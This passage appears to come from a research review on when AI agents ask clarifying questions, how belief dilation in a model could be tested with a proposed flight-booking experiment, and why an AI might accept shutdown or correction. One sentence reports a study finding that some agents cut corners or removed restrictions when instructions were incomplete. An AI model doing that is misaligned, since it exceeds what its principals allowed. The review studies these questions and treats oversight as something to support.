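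Other studies look at whether a model asks for clarification when it should. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had five models carry out shopping and household tasks, half of which left out something important. The agent rated its confidence in its next action and, separately, how incomplete the request was, and it asked a question when the second rating passed a threshold. Only the second rating measures a reason to ask, because an agent can be unsure how to do something and still know exactly what the user wants. On the household tasks, this method scored 73% higher than one with a single confidence rating, and 36% higher than one that also remembered its earlier ratings, on a measure that penalises both needless and missed questions.

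Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a model to ask better questions. In theory, the value of a question is the average reduction in uncertainty over all the answers the user might give. Calculating that average takes too much computation, so the training reward instead measures how much one answer from a simulated user raises the model's probability for the user's true goal. Across five agents, the method raised the success rate by 3.7% and added 0.3 steps per task.

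This reward can be negative after a single misleading answer, while not asking always earns zero. A question whose answers the model can't interpret would earn zero or less on average. This training should therefore teach a model to avoid messages that would dilate its beliefs, which is sensible when a clearer question is available. The simulated user knows the true goal and reveals it only when the question is specific, so the experiment never includes an answer that could point either way.

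In software engineering, *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that a model trained to ask only relevant questions that users could answer matched GPT-5's performance with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. On longer tasks, however, *LHAW* (2026) found that current agents have no robust way to recognise missing information, and that some cut corners or removed restrictions when instructions were incomplete.

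### A test that could detect dilation

Researchers have begun to combine credal sets with language models, as in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026), but no published study appears to have tested whether an AI's beliefs about a person's values dilate.

A single probability can't show dilation. If a model's probability that the user wants a plan fell from 0.9 to 0.7 whether the user answered "yes" or "no", the model would break the rule that its possible later beliefs must average out to its present one. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests for failures of this rule by checking whether a model's starting belief predicts which way that belief will change. A test of dilation needs a set of probabilities, each of which obeys the rule.

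The flight-booking task in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) would be a good starting point for a test of dilation. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. The user's preferences stay fixed, so the experimenters can compute the correct belief at every step. The test could send the user's answer through a relay and give several copies of a model different accounts of how the relay works, all consistent with what the user has said. Each copy would go through the same conversation once with "yes" and once with "no" as the relayed answer, and one would record its probability that the user wants a certain flight.

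A third version, with an empty message, would reveal changes caused only by a longer conversation. The table shows the expected results if every copy starts at 0.5.

| How the copies treat the relay | After "yes" | After "no" | After an empty message |
|---|---|---|---|
| They ignore it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| They think it is right 60–80% of the time | 0.6–0.8 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.5 |
| They think it is right 20–80% of the time | 0.2–0.8 | 0.2–0.8 | 0.5 |
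| They become erratic as the conversation grows | 0.4–0.6 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.4–0.6 |

Only the third row shows dilation caused by the message. A real model might not produce any of these patterns cleanly. *BED-LLM* (2025) found that language models often hold beliefs that conflict with answers given earlier in the same conversation. In *BayesBench* (2026), models worked out what type of film viewer a user was from the user's ratings, but less accurately than a Bayesian calculation did. The experimenters would therefore first need to confirm that each copy updates correctly when given the relay's accuracy.

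The experiment could then connect the result with deference by letting the model choose between booking the flight, asking the user, which carries a small penalty, and doing nothing. If the model follows the worst-case rule, dilation should lead a confident model to ask and a doubtful one to do nothing. Telling the model that the relay had passed several checks would show whether the doubt lasts.

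### Oversight that does not depend on doubt about the principal

An AI could also accept correction for a reason that doesn't depend on uncertainty about what its principal wants. Benavoli and colleagues propose one for shutdown. Their robot has two scales of value, one for complying with a shutdown instruction and one for the task, and it consults the second only to break ties on the first. No amount of success at the task can then justify ignoring the instruction, even if the robot is certain about the task. They leave open how to build this into a real system.

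Anthropic gives a different reason for an AI to accept correction in its constitution for Claude models, published in January 2026. Anthropic writes that Claude should generally put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. This reason could apply even to an AI that knew exactly what its principal wants, because its own values could still be flawed. The off-switch game excludes this doubt about the AI by assuming that the robot aims to maximise the human's utility.
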